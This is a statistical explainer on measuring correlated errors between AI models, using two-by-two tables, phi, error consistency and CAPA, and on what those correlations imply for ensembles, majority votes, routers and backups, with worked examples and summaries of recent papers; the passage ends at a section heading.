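# Do correlations between AI models' benchmark errors predict redundancy on new data?

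## What does it mean for two models' errors to be correlated, and how is it measured?

Two AI models have correlated errors when they get the same items wrong more often, or less often, than expected from their accuracies alone. People often use a group of models, called an ensemble, on one task so that when one model is wrong another may be right. This helps only to the extent that the models fail on different inputs. Engineers have built ensembles of classifiers (programs that sort inputs, such as photographs, into categories) since at least the 1990s, and they now also build them from large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

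In the simplest ensemble, every model answers and the most common answer is used. Another kind averages the probabilities that the models give to each possible answer. A router sends each input to the one model that seems most likely to handle it correctly. A backup model takes over when the main model stops working or when a check marks its answer as doubtful. None of these methods helps much with an input that every model gets wrong, because the vote includes no right answer, the router has no better model to choose, and the backup's answer is also wrong.

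*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) explains how combining two image classifiers can improve accuracy. If both models are right, the combination is nearly always right, and if both are wrong, it is nearly always wrong. An exception can occur when the models have different wrong first choices but the same correct second choice, which averaging may then rank first. If only one model is right, the combination takes the answer of the more confident model. Combining can therefore help or hurt mainly on inputs that exactly one model gets right.

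People usually estimate the number of such inputs from a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known right answers. Examples are ImageNet, which tests image classifiers on labelled photographs, and MMLU, which tests language models on multiple-choice exam questions. The benchmark distribution is the kind of data the benchmark samples, and the new distribution is the kind the models are given in use. Any difference between the two is called a distribution shift.

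There are a few main kinds of shift. The inputs may be new, as when a classifier trained on photographs is given pencil sketches. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, examined this kind of shift with pictures of objects that researchers had turned into line drawings and black silhouettes for an earlier study. The mix of familiar inputs may also change, as when a support model that did well on a test with equal numbers of billing and technical questions is used in a department where nine questions in ten are technical. Or the relation between input and answer may change. For example, the right answer to a question about a tax rate changes when the rate does, even if the wording of the question stays the same. A milder version of this affects only some feature of the input. Geirhos and colleagues also tested models on pictures that combine the shape of one object with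 the surface texture of another, which makes texture, normally a decent guide to what an object is, misleading. Real shifts tend to combine several of these kinds.

### One pair of models, one table

Take two models, A and B, and a benchmark of 1,000 items. Each model gets 900 right. Those two scores leave open how the misses line up, and for that one needs a count of the items in four groups:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
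|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **A wrong** | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Nearly all work in this field starts from a table like this one. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, reviewed ten statistics for how differently the members of an ensemble behave, and all ten use only the record of which items each model got right. They call this record an "oracle" output because producing it requires knowing the right answers. This limits where the statistics can be used, since the answers are known for a benchmark but generally not for the new distribution, at least not in time.

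The joint failure rate, which Kuncheva and Whitaker call "double fault", is the share of items that both models miss. Here it is 55 in 1,000 (the bottom right cell), or 5.5%. If A and B missed items independently, they would both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, so the observed rate is 5.5 times as high. For three or more models, the corresponding figure is the all-wrong rate, the share of items that all of them miss.

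The phi coefficient puts this excess on a standard scale. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of ones and zeros, one for right and zero for wrong. Call the four cells a (both right), b (only A right), c (only B right) and d (both wrong). Then

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Here the top line is 855 × 55 − 45 × 45 = 45,000 and the bottom line is 90,000, so phi is 0.5. It is zero if the models fail independently, and 1 if they miss exactly the same items. The same calculation is a little more transparent in shares than in counts. If A is wrong at the rate e₁ and B at the rate e₂, then

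joint failure rate = e₁e₂ + phi × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the additional overlap due to correlation. When both error rates are 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + phi × 9%.

A coefficient of 0.5 means that A and B fail together as often as they would if B copied A's result, right or wrong, on half of all items. This interpretation follows from *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), which considers a second model that copies the first with some probability and otherwise responds independently at its usual accuracy. When the two models are equally accurate, the paper's coefficient, which is related to phi and has the same value in this case, equals the copying probability. Of the 100 items A gets wrong, B would copy the failure on 50 and independently fail one in ten of the other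 50, giving 55 shared failures. B need not have learned anything from A, since two models can produce the same table because they learned from the same data or because some items are hard for all models.

For someone deciding whether to pay for a second model, the number of interest is usually redundancy: how often B is right when A is wrong. That comes from the bottom row alone, 45 out of 100, so 45%. Under independence it would have been 90%. For equally accurate models there is a shortcut,

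redundancy = accuracy × (1 − phi),

and since the accuracy of a good model is close to 1, redundancy is then roughly 1 − phi. This is about the most useful thing to remember about phi. It also brings out how misleading the word "moderate" would be for a phi of 0.5. At 90% accuracy such a phi multiplies joint failures by 5.5. At 99% accuracy it multiplies them by about 50, from 0.01% of items to roughly 0.5%. The protection that the second model gives is about the same in the two cases (45% and just under 50%). What has changed is how far reality falls short of what a person would calculate by multiplying the two error rates.

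The table also shows the maximum accuracy of any scheme that selects one of the two answers. A perfect router, which always selects a correct answer when either model gives one, would still get the 55 items in the bottom right cell wrong. It would therefore reach 94.5% with this pair, compared with 99% for a pair with independent errors. Real schemes do worse because they sometimes select the wrong answer on the 90 items where only one model is right.

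Other statistics based on the same four cells can give very different values. Yule's Q, which Kuncheva and Whitaker preferred to phi because it is simpler to calculate, is (ad − bc) / (ad + bc). For A and B, Q is 0.92, while phi is 0.5. A reader therefore needs to know which formula produced a reported "correlation of errors" before comparing it with another.

### Models of unequal accuracy

Suppose a third model, C, gets 800 items right and misses every item that A misses plus another 100. C is worthless as a backup for A because it also fails on all 100 items where A fails. Ideally, the correlation would be 1 here, but phi is only 0.67.

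That is the highest value phi can take for these two accuracies. Phi can equal 1 only if both models miss exactly the same items, which is impossible when their error rates differ. If e₁ is the smaller error rate and e₂ the larger, the maximum is √(e₁(1 − e₂) / (e₂(1 − e₁))), which drops quickly as the accuracies move apart. For a model at 95% accuracy and one at 60%, the maximum is 0.28, so a phi that looks low may mean that the weaker model misses every item the stronger one misses. Q does not have this ceiling, and equals 1 whenever one model misses every item the other misses.

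Phi also has a floor. Two models with 90% accuracy that never fail on the same item have a phi of −0.11, because even independent errors would coincide on only 1% of items. Their redundancy is still 100%. A phi slightly below zero is therefore the best result two accurate models can achieve and does not indicate a weak effect.

When two models differ in accuracy, redundancy also depends on which one is the backup. C adds nothing to A because it misses every question A misses, but A is right on half of C's 200 misses. Phi is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show this difference. Neither does "generalized diversity", a measure listed by Kuncheva and Whitaker that equals one minus the ratio of the joint failure rate to the models' average error rate. It is 33% for A and C, although C is right on 0% of A's misses and A is right on 50% of C's.

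The measure that researchers on image classifiers mostly use is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced to find out whether such classifiers make their mistakes on the same pictures as people do. It starts from the share of items on which two observers are both right or both wrong. For A and B that is 0.91. By itself this figure is nearly meaningless, since two accurate observers will mostly both be right whatever their mistakes look like. So they subtract the overlap to be expected from independent observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

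expected overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which is 0.82 here, and divide the remainder by the most it could have been:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

The result is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. This is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists and doctors use to measure agreement between human raters. Here it is computed from whether each model's answers were right or wrong, rather than from the answers themselves.

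Error consistency and phi are both rescaled covariances. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper that compares vision models with human observers, rewrites error consistency in this form. For right-or-wrong records, the covariance is the joint failure rate minus the product of the two error rates (0.055 − 0.01 = 0.045 for A and B). Phi divides the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, while error consistency doubles it and divides by one minus the expected overlap. The two measures are equal when the models' accuracies are equal, as they are for A and B. When the accuracies differ, error consistency is closer to zero. For A and C it is 0.62, compared with a phi of 0.67.

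So error consistency has phi's ceiling problem in a slightly worse form. Klein and colleagues rightly emphasize that earlier work compared observers whose accuracies were so far apart that the value had to be low, whichever items each observer got wrong. (They also write that equal accuracies allow the entire range from −1 to 1. That is correct for the upper end, but a value of −1 is possible only when both accuracies are 50%. For two models at 90%, the bounds that Geirhos and colleagues derived give the same −0.11 as above.) If both models are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero, and if exactly one is perfect, error consistency is zero whatever the other's accuracy. As one remedy, Klein and colleagues suggest choosing items so that the reference observer gets half of them right. The value then equals the copying probability again, whatever the other observer's accuracy. This works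 for experiments on perception, where the experimenter can make pictures harder at will. It is less useful for measuring failures on ordinary work, because a test set selected for difficulty is no longer a sample of that work.

Geirhos and colleagues left the ordinary correlation coefficient out of their comparison because, they say, it is not a suitable measure of agreement. That seems fair for the question they were asking, since two observers with different accuracies do behave differently, and a measure of how alike they are may well reflect that. When estimating redundancy, though, this is a nuisance, because the difference in accuracy lowers the number for a reason unrelated to shared failures. Phi alone does not determine Q, error consistency or redundancy, so it is safest to report the joint failure rate and both accuracies. Those three figures determine the entire two-by-two table,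 from which anyone can compute all of these measures, including redundancy in either direction.

### Which wrong answer, and how confidently

A right-or-wrong record treats all mistakes alike. If two models both miss a four-option multiple-choice question, they may have chosen the same wrong option or different ones, but the table counts both cases in the same cell.

Whether two models choose the same wrong answer matters a lot when people take a vote among models or treat agreement as a sign that answers can be trusted. In a vote, wrong answers win only when they concentrate on one option. The overlap makes no difference to a backup used only when the first model breaks down. Suppose A and B pick the same wrong option on 33 of their 55 shared misses. Someone comparing their answers would see a disagreement on the other 22 and could investigate, but would get no warning on the 33. Plain agreement,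 the share of items on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong, is (855 + 33) / 1,000, or 88.8%. Of those 888 matching answers, 3.7% are wrong, compared with a 10% error rate for either model alone. Checking one model against the other therefore helps here, though far less than it would if their wrong answers were spread across different options.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure this concentration by agreement when both models are wrong, which is the share of the items both models miss on which they give the same wrong answer. For A and B it is 33 / 55, or 60%. The natural baseline is the agreement expected from two models guessing evenly among the wrong options, which is one in three on questions with four options and one in nine on questions with ten. One leaderboard in their data has questions with three to ten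 options, mostly ten, and its chance level is 0.127.

Overall agreement rises with accuracy because two good models often agree just by both being right, so Kim and colleagues chose to measure agreement only when both models are wrong. This removes that inflation but ignores how often both models are wrong. A pair that fails together on 1% of items and a pair that fails together on 10% can both show 60% agreement when wrong, though the second pair has ten times as many shared failures. The statistic is therefore an incomplete measure of redundancy and should always appear next to a joint failure rate.

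The even-guessing baseline can be too low because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. Test writers include options that look right, and if nearly everyone who misses a question picks the same one, two models with nothing particular in common will agree on it well over one time in three. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses an empirical baseline instead. For each pair of models, it uses the remaining models in the study to estimate, question by question, how often two wrong answers coincide. The paper also uses a different measure, which divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. For A and B that is 33 out of 145, or 23%. Both models are wrong in 38% of those 145 cases, and they give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. The measure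 is the product of these two percentages, so it falls if either one falls. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so the paper samples several answers from each model and pools every pairing of one model's runs with the other's.

What still goes missing in all of this is confidence. A model that gives its chosen option a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% count the same. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a single measure that adjusts for accuracy, tells different mistakes apart and uses the models' probabilities. They needed it to study language models that grade or train other language models, where (they report) mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, and it has the same outer form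 as error consistency:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two ingredients are new. For observed agreement, take one item, multiply the probability that the first model gives to an option by the probability that the second gives to the same option, and add up these products over all the options. The sum is the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The average of this over all items is the observed agreement, and it needs no answer key. Chance agreement does need one. Write q₁ and q₂ for the average probability that each model gives to the right option, and k for the number of options. Then

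chance agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) / (k − 1),

with 1 / (k − 1) averaged over the items if the number of options varies. The second term assumes that an independent model would spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so the doubt about tempting options applies to CAPA as well. On questions with free-form answers, where the possible wrong answers are endless, Goel and colleagues recommend dropping that term altogether and counting exact matches.

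If probabilities are not available, one can assign 1 to the chosen answer and 0 to the others. For A and B on four-option questions, observed agreement is then 0.888, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 / 3 = 0.8133, and CAPA is 0.40. CAPA would be 0.52 if the two models had picked the same wrong option on all 55 questions they both missed, and 0.22 if they had done so on none of them. Phi is 0.5 in all three cases.

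An example from Goel and colleagues shows how using the models' probabilities changes the measured similarity. Two models answer two questions with two options each. The first model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.8 on the other, and the second model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is right on the first question and wrong on the second. Both models choose the first option each time, so they both score 50% and their error consistency is 1, the maximum. When agreement is calculated from the probabilities, observed agreement is only 0.61 and chance agreement is 0.505, which gives a CAPA of 0.21.

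Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that error consistency overestimates similarity. Whether it does depends on how the models answer. If they sample their answers from those probabilities, 0.21 describes their behaviour reasonably well. If they always give their top choice, they fail together every time, and 0.21 makes them look safer than they are. The effect can be large. For example, if a model always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.9 and is right on 90% of two-option questions, the formula gives a CAPA of 0.39 between the model and an exact copy of itself, even though the copy offers no protection against the original's errors when each gives its top choice. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA never quite reaches 1 and note that it approaches 1 as models become certain, so this behaviour is by design. A low CAPA can therefore reflect uncertainty in the models' answers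 as well as differences between them, and the version that uses only chosen answers is the better guide to a system that acts on top choices.

The table below shows the measures for A with B and for A with the weaker C, assuming that A and C, like A and B, choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both miss.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | What does not affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
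| Redundancy for A | 45% | 0% | which wrong answer, confidence |
| Joint failure rate | 5.5% | 10% | which wrong answer, confidence |
| Phi | 0.50 | 0.67 | which wrong answer, confidence |
| Yule's Q | 0.92 | 1.00 | which wrong answer, confidence |
| Error consistency | 0.50 | 0.62 | which wrong answer, confidence |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 60% | how often both are wrong, confidence |
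| Same wrong answer, among items with any miss | 23% | 30% | confidence |
| CAPA, chosen answers only | 0.40 | 0.49 | confidence |

The joint failure rate does not correct for accuracy. A rate of 10% would be unremarkable for two models that are each wrong a third of the time, but it is the worst possible rate for A and C. Phi, error consistency and CAPA do correct for accuracy, but as a result, the value that means "no protection" changes with the models' accuracies.

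### Correlated scores are something else

People could easily confuse correlation between models' errors with correlation between benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measures the latter by checking whether models that rank high on one benchmark also rank high on another. It reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (15, according to its notes on method). A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. Even benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, have a median correlation of 0.68.

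Epoch AI's figure is calculated across models, each with one score per benchmark, whereas phi is calculated across items, each with one result per model. The two measure different things, and Epoch AI's figure shows that strong models tend to be strong on most tests. The figure also depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI notes that one set of results spans models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A sample of recent models with similar abilities may well give a lower figure.

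A larger study, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), found a similar pattern. It used public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with a little under a quarter of the possible scores available. Two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and predicted them from the others, the median error was 4.6 points. These results do not imply that models are nearly interchangeable or that they fail in the same ways. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails, which a predicted score cannot.

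A model's benchmark score gives only the row totals or the column totals of the two-by-two table. If two models each score 90% on 1,000 items, each misses 100, but the number they both miss (the bottom right cell) can be anything from 0 to 100. At 0, phi is −0.11 and each model correctly answers every item the other misses, while at 100, phi is 1 and the second model corrects none of the first's errors. Both pairs would have the same place in Epoch AI's rankings and in the matrix of Zeng and Papailiopoulos.

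Two models' scores put some limits on how many errors they share. The joint failure rate cannot be larger than the smaller of the two error rates, so if scores on a new benchmark are predictable to within a few points, the highest possible joint failure rate is too. The scores guarantee some shared errors only if the two error rates add up to more than 100%. For example, two models that each miss 70% of a test must both fail on at least 40% of the items. On tests where people would consider relying on a model, the two error rates add up to well under 100%, and finding out how many errors the models share requires comparing their answers item by item.

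## When does a correlation tell how much an ensemble will gain?

A correlation answers this question fully in one case, when the models predict numbers and the ensemble averages them. Suppose n models forecast tomorrow's temperature. Each is right on average, its errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Here that means n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum of the forecasts by n to get their average divides its variance by n², so

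variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of two models has 75% of the variance of a single model, an ensemble of ten has 55%, and no ensemble has less than 50%. The formula does not assume a particular error distribution. If the correlation differs from pair to pair, the formula is still exact with the mean correlation as ρ, as long as the variances are equal.

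The condition that each model is right on average matters because the correlation between errors doesn't reflect a bias the models share. If every forecast is two degrees too high, their average is also two degrees too high, but this doesn't affect the correlation, which measures only how errors vary around their means. New data can therefore introduce a shared bias without changing ρ.

Averaging m independent models would leave a variance of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of models,

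effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent models. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, no matter how many models are added. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) also derives this limit for large groups of classifiers. The formula for the effective number comes from survey research, where statisticians use it to discount interviews with people who are likely to give similar answers.

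### A market of ten copies

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to a simulated prediction market. Traders buy shares in possible answers, and the price of a share serves as the group's probability for that answer. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They answered questions with one right and one wrong option from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. In each of three rounds, each copy saw the current price and bet only if its stated confidence in its preferred answer was higher than that answer's price.

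The copies could disagree because the model chooses its words partly at random. Even so, the correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5 to 40 copies all had an effective number of independent forecasters between 1.41 and 1.48. Their accuracy was between 66.0% and 69.6%, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Begin and colleagues write that the ten-copy market fails to match a single copy, but its accuracy of 67.6% has a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points, so there may be no difference. The correlation between errors was 0.40 for copies of different models, which would make ten traders equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

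The paper attributes much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training step that makes a model more likely to give answers that raters prefer. In Tulu 3, an openly documented model of similar size, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 before this step to 0.80 after it, while accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.7%.

The figure of 1.4 describes an average. A market differs slightly because it gives more weight to traders who have won money, so Begin and colleagues call the figure a proxy. It also has to be read together with accuracy, because the formula compares the group with independent models that are as accurate as its members. When Begin and colleagues made the copies' answers much more random, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the effective number rose to 3.4, largely because the copies made more random mistakes. Their accuracy dropped from 69.5% to 61.9%.

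The formula measures redundancy only if it uses the correlation between the models' errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) instead uses the correlation between the models' outputs to estimate that five language models provide about 1.6 independent evaluations. This method would count five perfect models as one, because they would always give the same output.

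### Why pairwise correlations do not determine a vote

A majority vote depends on whether more than half of the models are wrong on the same item. With three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often this happens. For example, suppose groups X and Y each contain three models that answer two-option questions, and each model is wrong half the time. If 1 means wrong and 0 means right, 100 means that only the first model is wrong. In group X, the only patterns are 111, 100, 010 and 001, all equally likely. In group Y, the only patterns are 000, 110, 101 and 011, also equally likely.

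| | Group X | Independent models | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Any given pair both wrong | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority wrong | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| All three wrong | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

Every pair in the table has a correlation of zero, so the effective number is three in each column. But the majority vote in group X is wrong only on the pattern 111, while the majority vote in group Y is wrong on three of its four patterns.

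The variance formula still holds here. The number of wrong models has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75 in all three columns. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the formula to the share of correct votes and shows that, for models with accuracy p, the share's variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. But the result of a vote depends on how often the share falls below one half, which can differ a lot between distributions with the same mean and variance.

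Correlation can also fail to determine an ensemble's gain when its models are right more than half the time. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed all 28 ways in which three classifiers can each get six out of ten items right. In three of the 28, Yule's Q is 0.33 for every pair, yet the majority is right on eight items in one, six in another and four in the last. Lower dependence doesn't guarantee a more accurate majority. In another arrangement, Q is 0.33 for two pairs and −0.50 for the third, and the majority gets only five items right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in research on juries and elections, where theorists have calculated the best and worst majority accuracy compatible with what they know about the voters.

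Large groups have this problem too, even when all the votes come from one model. Independent samples from one model have correlated errors because some items are harder than others. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of items on which the model's most common answer is right as more samples are added. Suppose a model gets 70% of two-option questions right overall. It might be right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 55% on the rest, or 77.5% of the time on four-fifths of them and 40% on the remaining fifth. The correlation between two samples' errors is 0.11 in both cases, but with enough samples, the vote gets every question right in the first case and only 80% of them in the second.

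To get from a correlation to the accuracy of a vote, one has to assume something about how the errors arise. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each model has a hidden score on each item. The score combines a part common to all models with a part of the model's own, both normally distributed, and the model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If a single model's error rate is e and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, then for a very large group

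error rate of the vote = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With e at 20% and ρ at 0.5, the vote is wrong 11.7% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a model of the same kind with correlations measured between openly available language models from different families. Leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of those correlations, a very large group of models with 80% accuracy would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as one model alone.

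The ρ in this formula is a correlation between hidden scores. When the models' errors are positively correlated, ρ is higher than phi, so using phi in its place makes the vote look better than it is. The formula also assumes a normal distribution, which real errors may not follow. Under that assumption, zero correlation implies independence, which rules out both group X and group Y.

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives only an upper limit on the vote's error rate, but does not need such a model. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall a given distance below its mean. For n models with accuracy p above one half, the share of correct votes has variance v = p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where ρ is now phi. The vote's error rate is then at most v / (v + (p − ½)²).

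This bound is often too loose to be useful. For a very large group of models with 90% accuracy and a phi of 0.5, it is 22%, more than twice a single model's 10% error rate. Phi would have to be below about 0.2 for the bound to guarantee any gain. The paper also concludes that reducing correlation improves the accuracy of the vote. That doesn't follow, because lowering the upper limit on an error rate doesn't necessarily lower the error rate.

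The effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote well in practice either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models as judges that decide which of two responses is better. On one set of 400 comparisons, three leading models from different companies had an effective number of 1.4 and a majority accuracy of 93.3%. A mixed group of eleven judges, including weaker ones, had an effective number of 3.8 but a majority accuracy of 91.5%, a difference of about seven comparisons. On another set of 300, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Judges in the mixed group were much less accurate on average on the first set (78% compared with 92%), which the effective number doesn't take into account.

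Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors became concentrated in a smaller subgroup of judges, the average correlation could fall while the majority vote became less reliable. The judges outside the subgroup don't share its mistakes, which lowers the average, but the subgroup can still be large enough to change the outcome of the vote.

### The ceiling on choosing among the models' answers

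A rule that returns one of the models' answers is wrong whenever all the models are wrong. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed one minus the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This ceiling applies to votes, routers and backups. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a study of 67 language models, makes this point and credits the idea to earlier work on classifiers. The ceiling does not apply to rules that can produce an answer none of the models gave. The average of two temperature forecasts can be exactly right when one is too high and the other too low, and a language model that reads several wrong answers may still write a correct one.

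With two models, the all-wrong rate is the joint failure rate, which can be calculated from phi and the two accuracies. With three or more, pairwise correlations no longer determine it. Group X has a ceiling of 75%, and its majority vote is right 75% of the time. Group Y has a ceiling of 100%, but its majority vote is right only 25% of the time. Ranking the groups by their ceilings would therefore favour Group Y, even though its vote is far less accurate.

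The ceiling is the accuracy of a selector that always picks a right answer when at least one model gives one. A vote picks the most common answer, and its accuracy can be far below the ceiling. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of 1,000 items, so the ceiling was 94.9%. The majority vote was right on 72.0%, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). On the remaining 22.9%, at least one model had the right answer but the vote did not select it. Weighting the models by their accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to infer how reliable each one is, closed little of the gap between the vote's accuracy and the accuracy Kohli calculated for independent models.

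In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions. That ceiling is about 14 points above their majority vote, which was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A high ceiling is weak evidence of knowledge on multiple-choice questions, although the paper describes the group as knowing answers that a vote can't recover. If fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions, because all fifteen would miss only 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%. Adding even a useless model can never lower the ceiling, so a large pool of weak models can have a very high one.

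A selector can beat the best single model by at most the share of items that this model gets wrong and some other model gets right. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) found that this share was above zero in every combination of two to four models from a pool of 30 language models. But a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of the three-model combinations. That comparison somewhat favours the best member, because Kim identified it on the same questions used for the comparison. When he chose the best member on half of the questions and tested on the other half, the vote won in 19% of cases.

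Replacing a model with a more accurate one can lower the ceiling. For two models with error rates e₁ and e₂, the joint failure rate is e₁e₂ plus the covariance of their errors. Lowering e₂ reduces the first term by e₁ times the improvement, but the joint failure rate still rises if the covariance increases by more than that. *SpecLook* (2026) derives this condition and gives an example with two models that answer questions about images, the Scout and the Overseer. Giving the Overseer a view that it shares with the Scout reduced the Overseer's error rate from 18.7% to 15.5% on 6,294 questions, but the error correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.54 and the joint failure rate rose by 0.41 percentage points. On balance, the Overseer improved only on questions that the Scout already got right.

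### What disagreement adds

People can observe disagreement between models without knowing the right answers, and for numerical predictions there is an exact link between disagreement and error. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that

squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − ambiguity,

where the ambiguity is the average squared distance between the models' predictions and their mean. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. Their mean prediction is 10.5, each is 2.5 away from it, and the ambiguity is 6.25. The squared error of the mean is 0.25, which is 6.5 minus 6.25.

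This holds on every item, whatever the correlation, so the averaged prediction never has a larger squared error than the models' mean squared error, though it can do worse than the best model. In the equal-variance case at the start of this section, the expected ambiguity is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n), which equals the reduction in variance from the correlation formula.

Only the ambiguity can be calculated without the true values. Because a squared error cannot be negative, the ambiguity is a lower limit on the models' average squared error, as Krogh and Vedelsby note. Strong disagreement on new data therefore proves that at least some models have large errors. Close agreement does not prove that the models are accurate, since models that share a mistake also agree.

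*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to other ways of scoring predictions, such as cross-entropy, which penalizes a classifier more the less probability it gave to the right answer. For such scores, the ensemble's expected loss is the noise in the data plus the models' average bias and average variance, minus a diversity term that depends only on the predictions. The models have to be combined in the way that matches the score, for example by an ordinary average for squared error and by a rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities for cross-entropy.

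More diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same. In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, an ensemble of small networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but did worse because its individual networks were weaker.

For answers scored simply as right or wrong, no such formula exists. Wood and colleagues prove that, whatever rule combines the models, the difference between their average error rate and the ensemble's error rate depends on the correct answers. Groups X and Y look the same to someone who sees only the models' answers, because both are unanimous on 25% of two-option questions and split two to one on the other 75%. Both also have an average error rate of 50%, yet voting lowers the error rate by 25 points in group X and raises it by 25 points in group Y.

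For a pair of models there is a simpler relation, which Kim uses in his analysis:

average error rate = joint failure rate + half the share of items that exactly one model gets right.

For models A and B from the previous section, the average error rate (10%) equals the joint failure rate (5.5%) plus half the share of questions that exactly one model gets wrong (9%). On two-option questions, exactly one model is wrong whenever the two disagree, so that share can be measured without labels. The average error rate is still unknown, and any mistake in estimating it changes the estimated joint failure rate by the same amount.

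### The same correlation at a lower accuracy

Even for two models, predicting how often both will fail on new data requires their error rates on that data as well as the correlation from the benchmark. If phi stays at 0.5 and both models have error rate e on the new data, the joint failure rate is e² + 0.5 × e(1 − e).

| Accuracy of each model | Joint failure rate | Joint failure rate if independent | Redundancy | Largest possible gain over one model |
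|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 49.5% | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 5.5% | 1% | 45% | 4.5 points |
| 80% | 12% | 4% | 40% | 8 points |
| 70% | 19.5% | 9% | 35% | 10.5 points |

If both models' accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and phi stays the same, the joint failure rate rises from 5.5% to 19.5%. The second model is right on 35% of the first model's errors, down from 45%. Yet the most that a perfect selector could gain over one model more than doubles, because there are more errors to correct. An ensemble can therefore add more accuracy on harder data even though both models fail together far more often.

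A lower correlation could offset only part of this. Even independent models with 70% accuracy would both be wrong on 9% of items. To keep the joint failure rate at 5.5%, phi would have to fall to about −0.17, meaning the models would both be wrong less often than expected by chance.

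## How much of a measured correlation comes from the benchmark itself?

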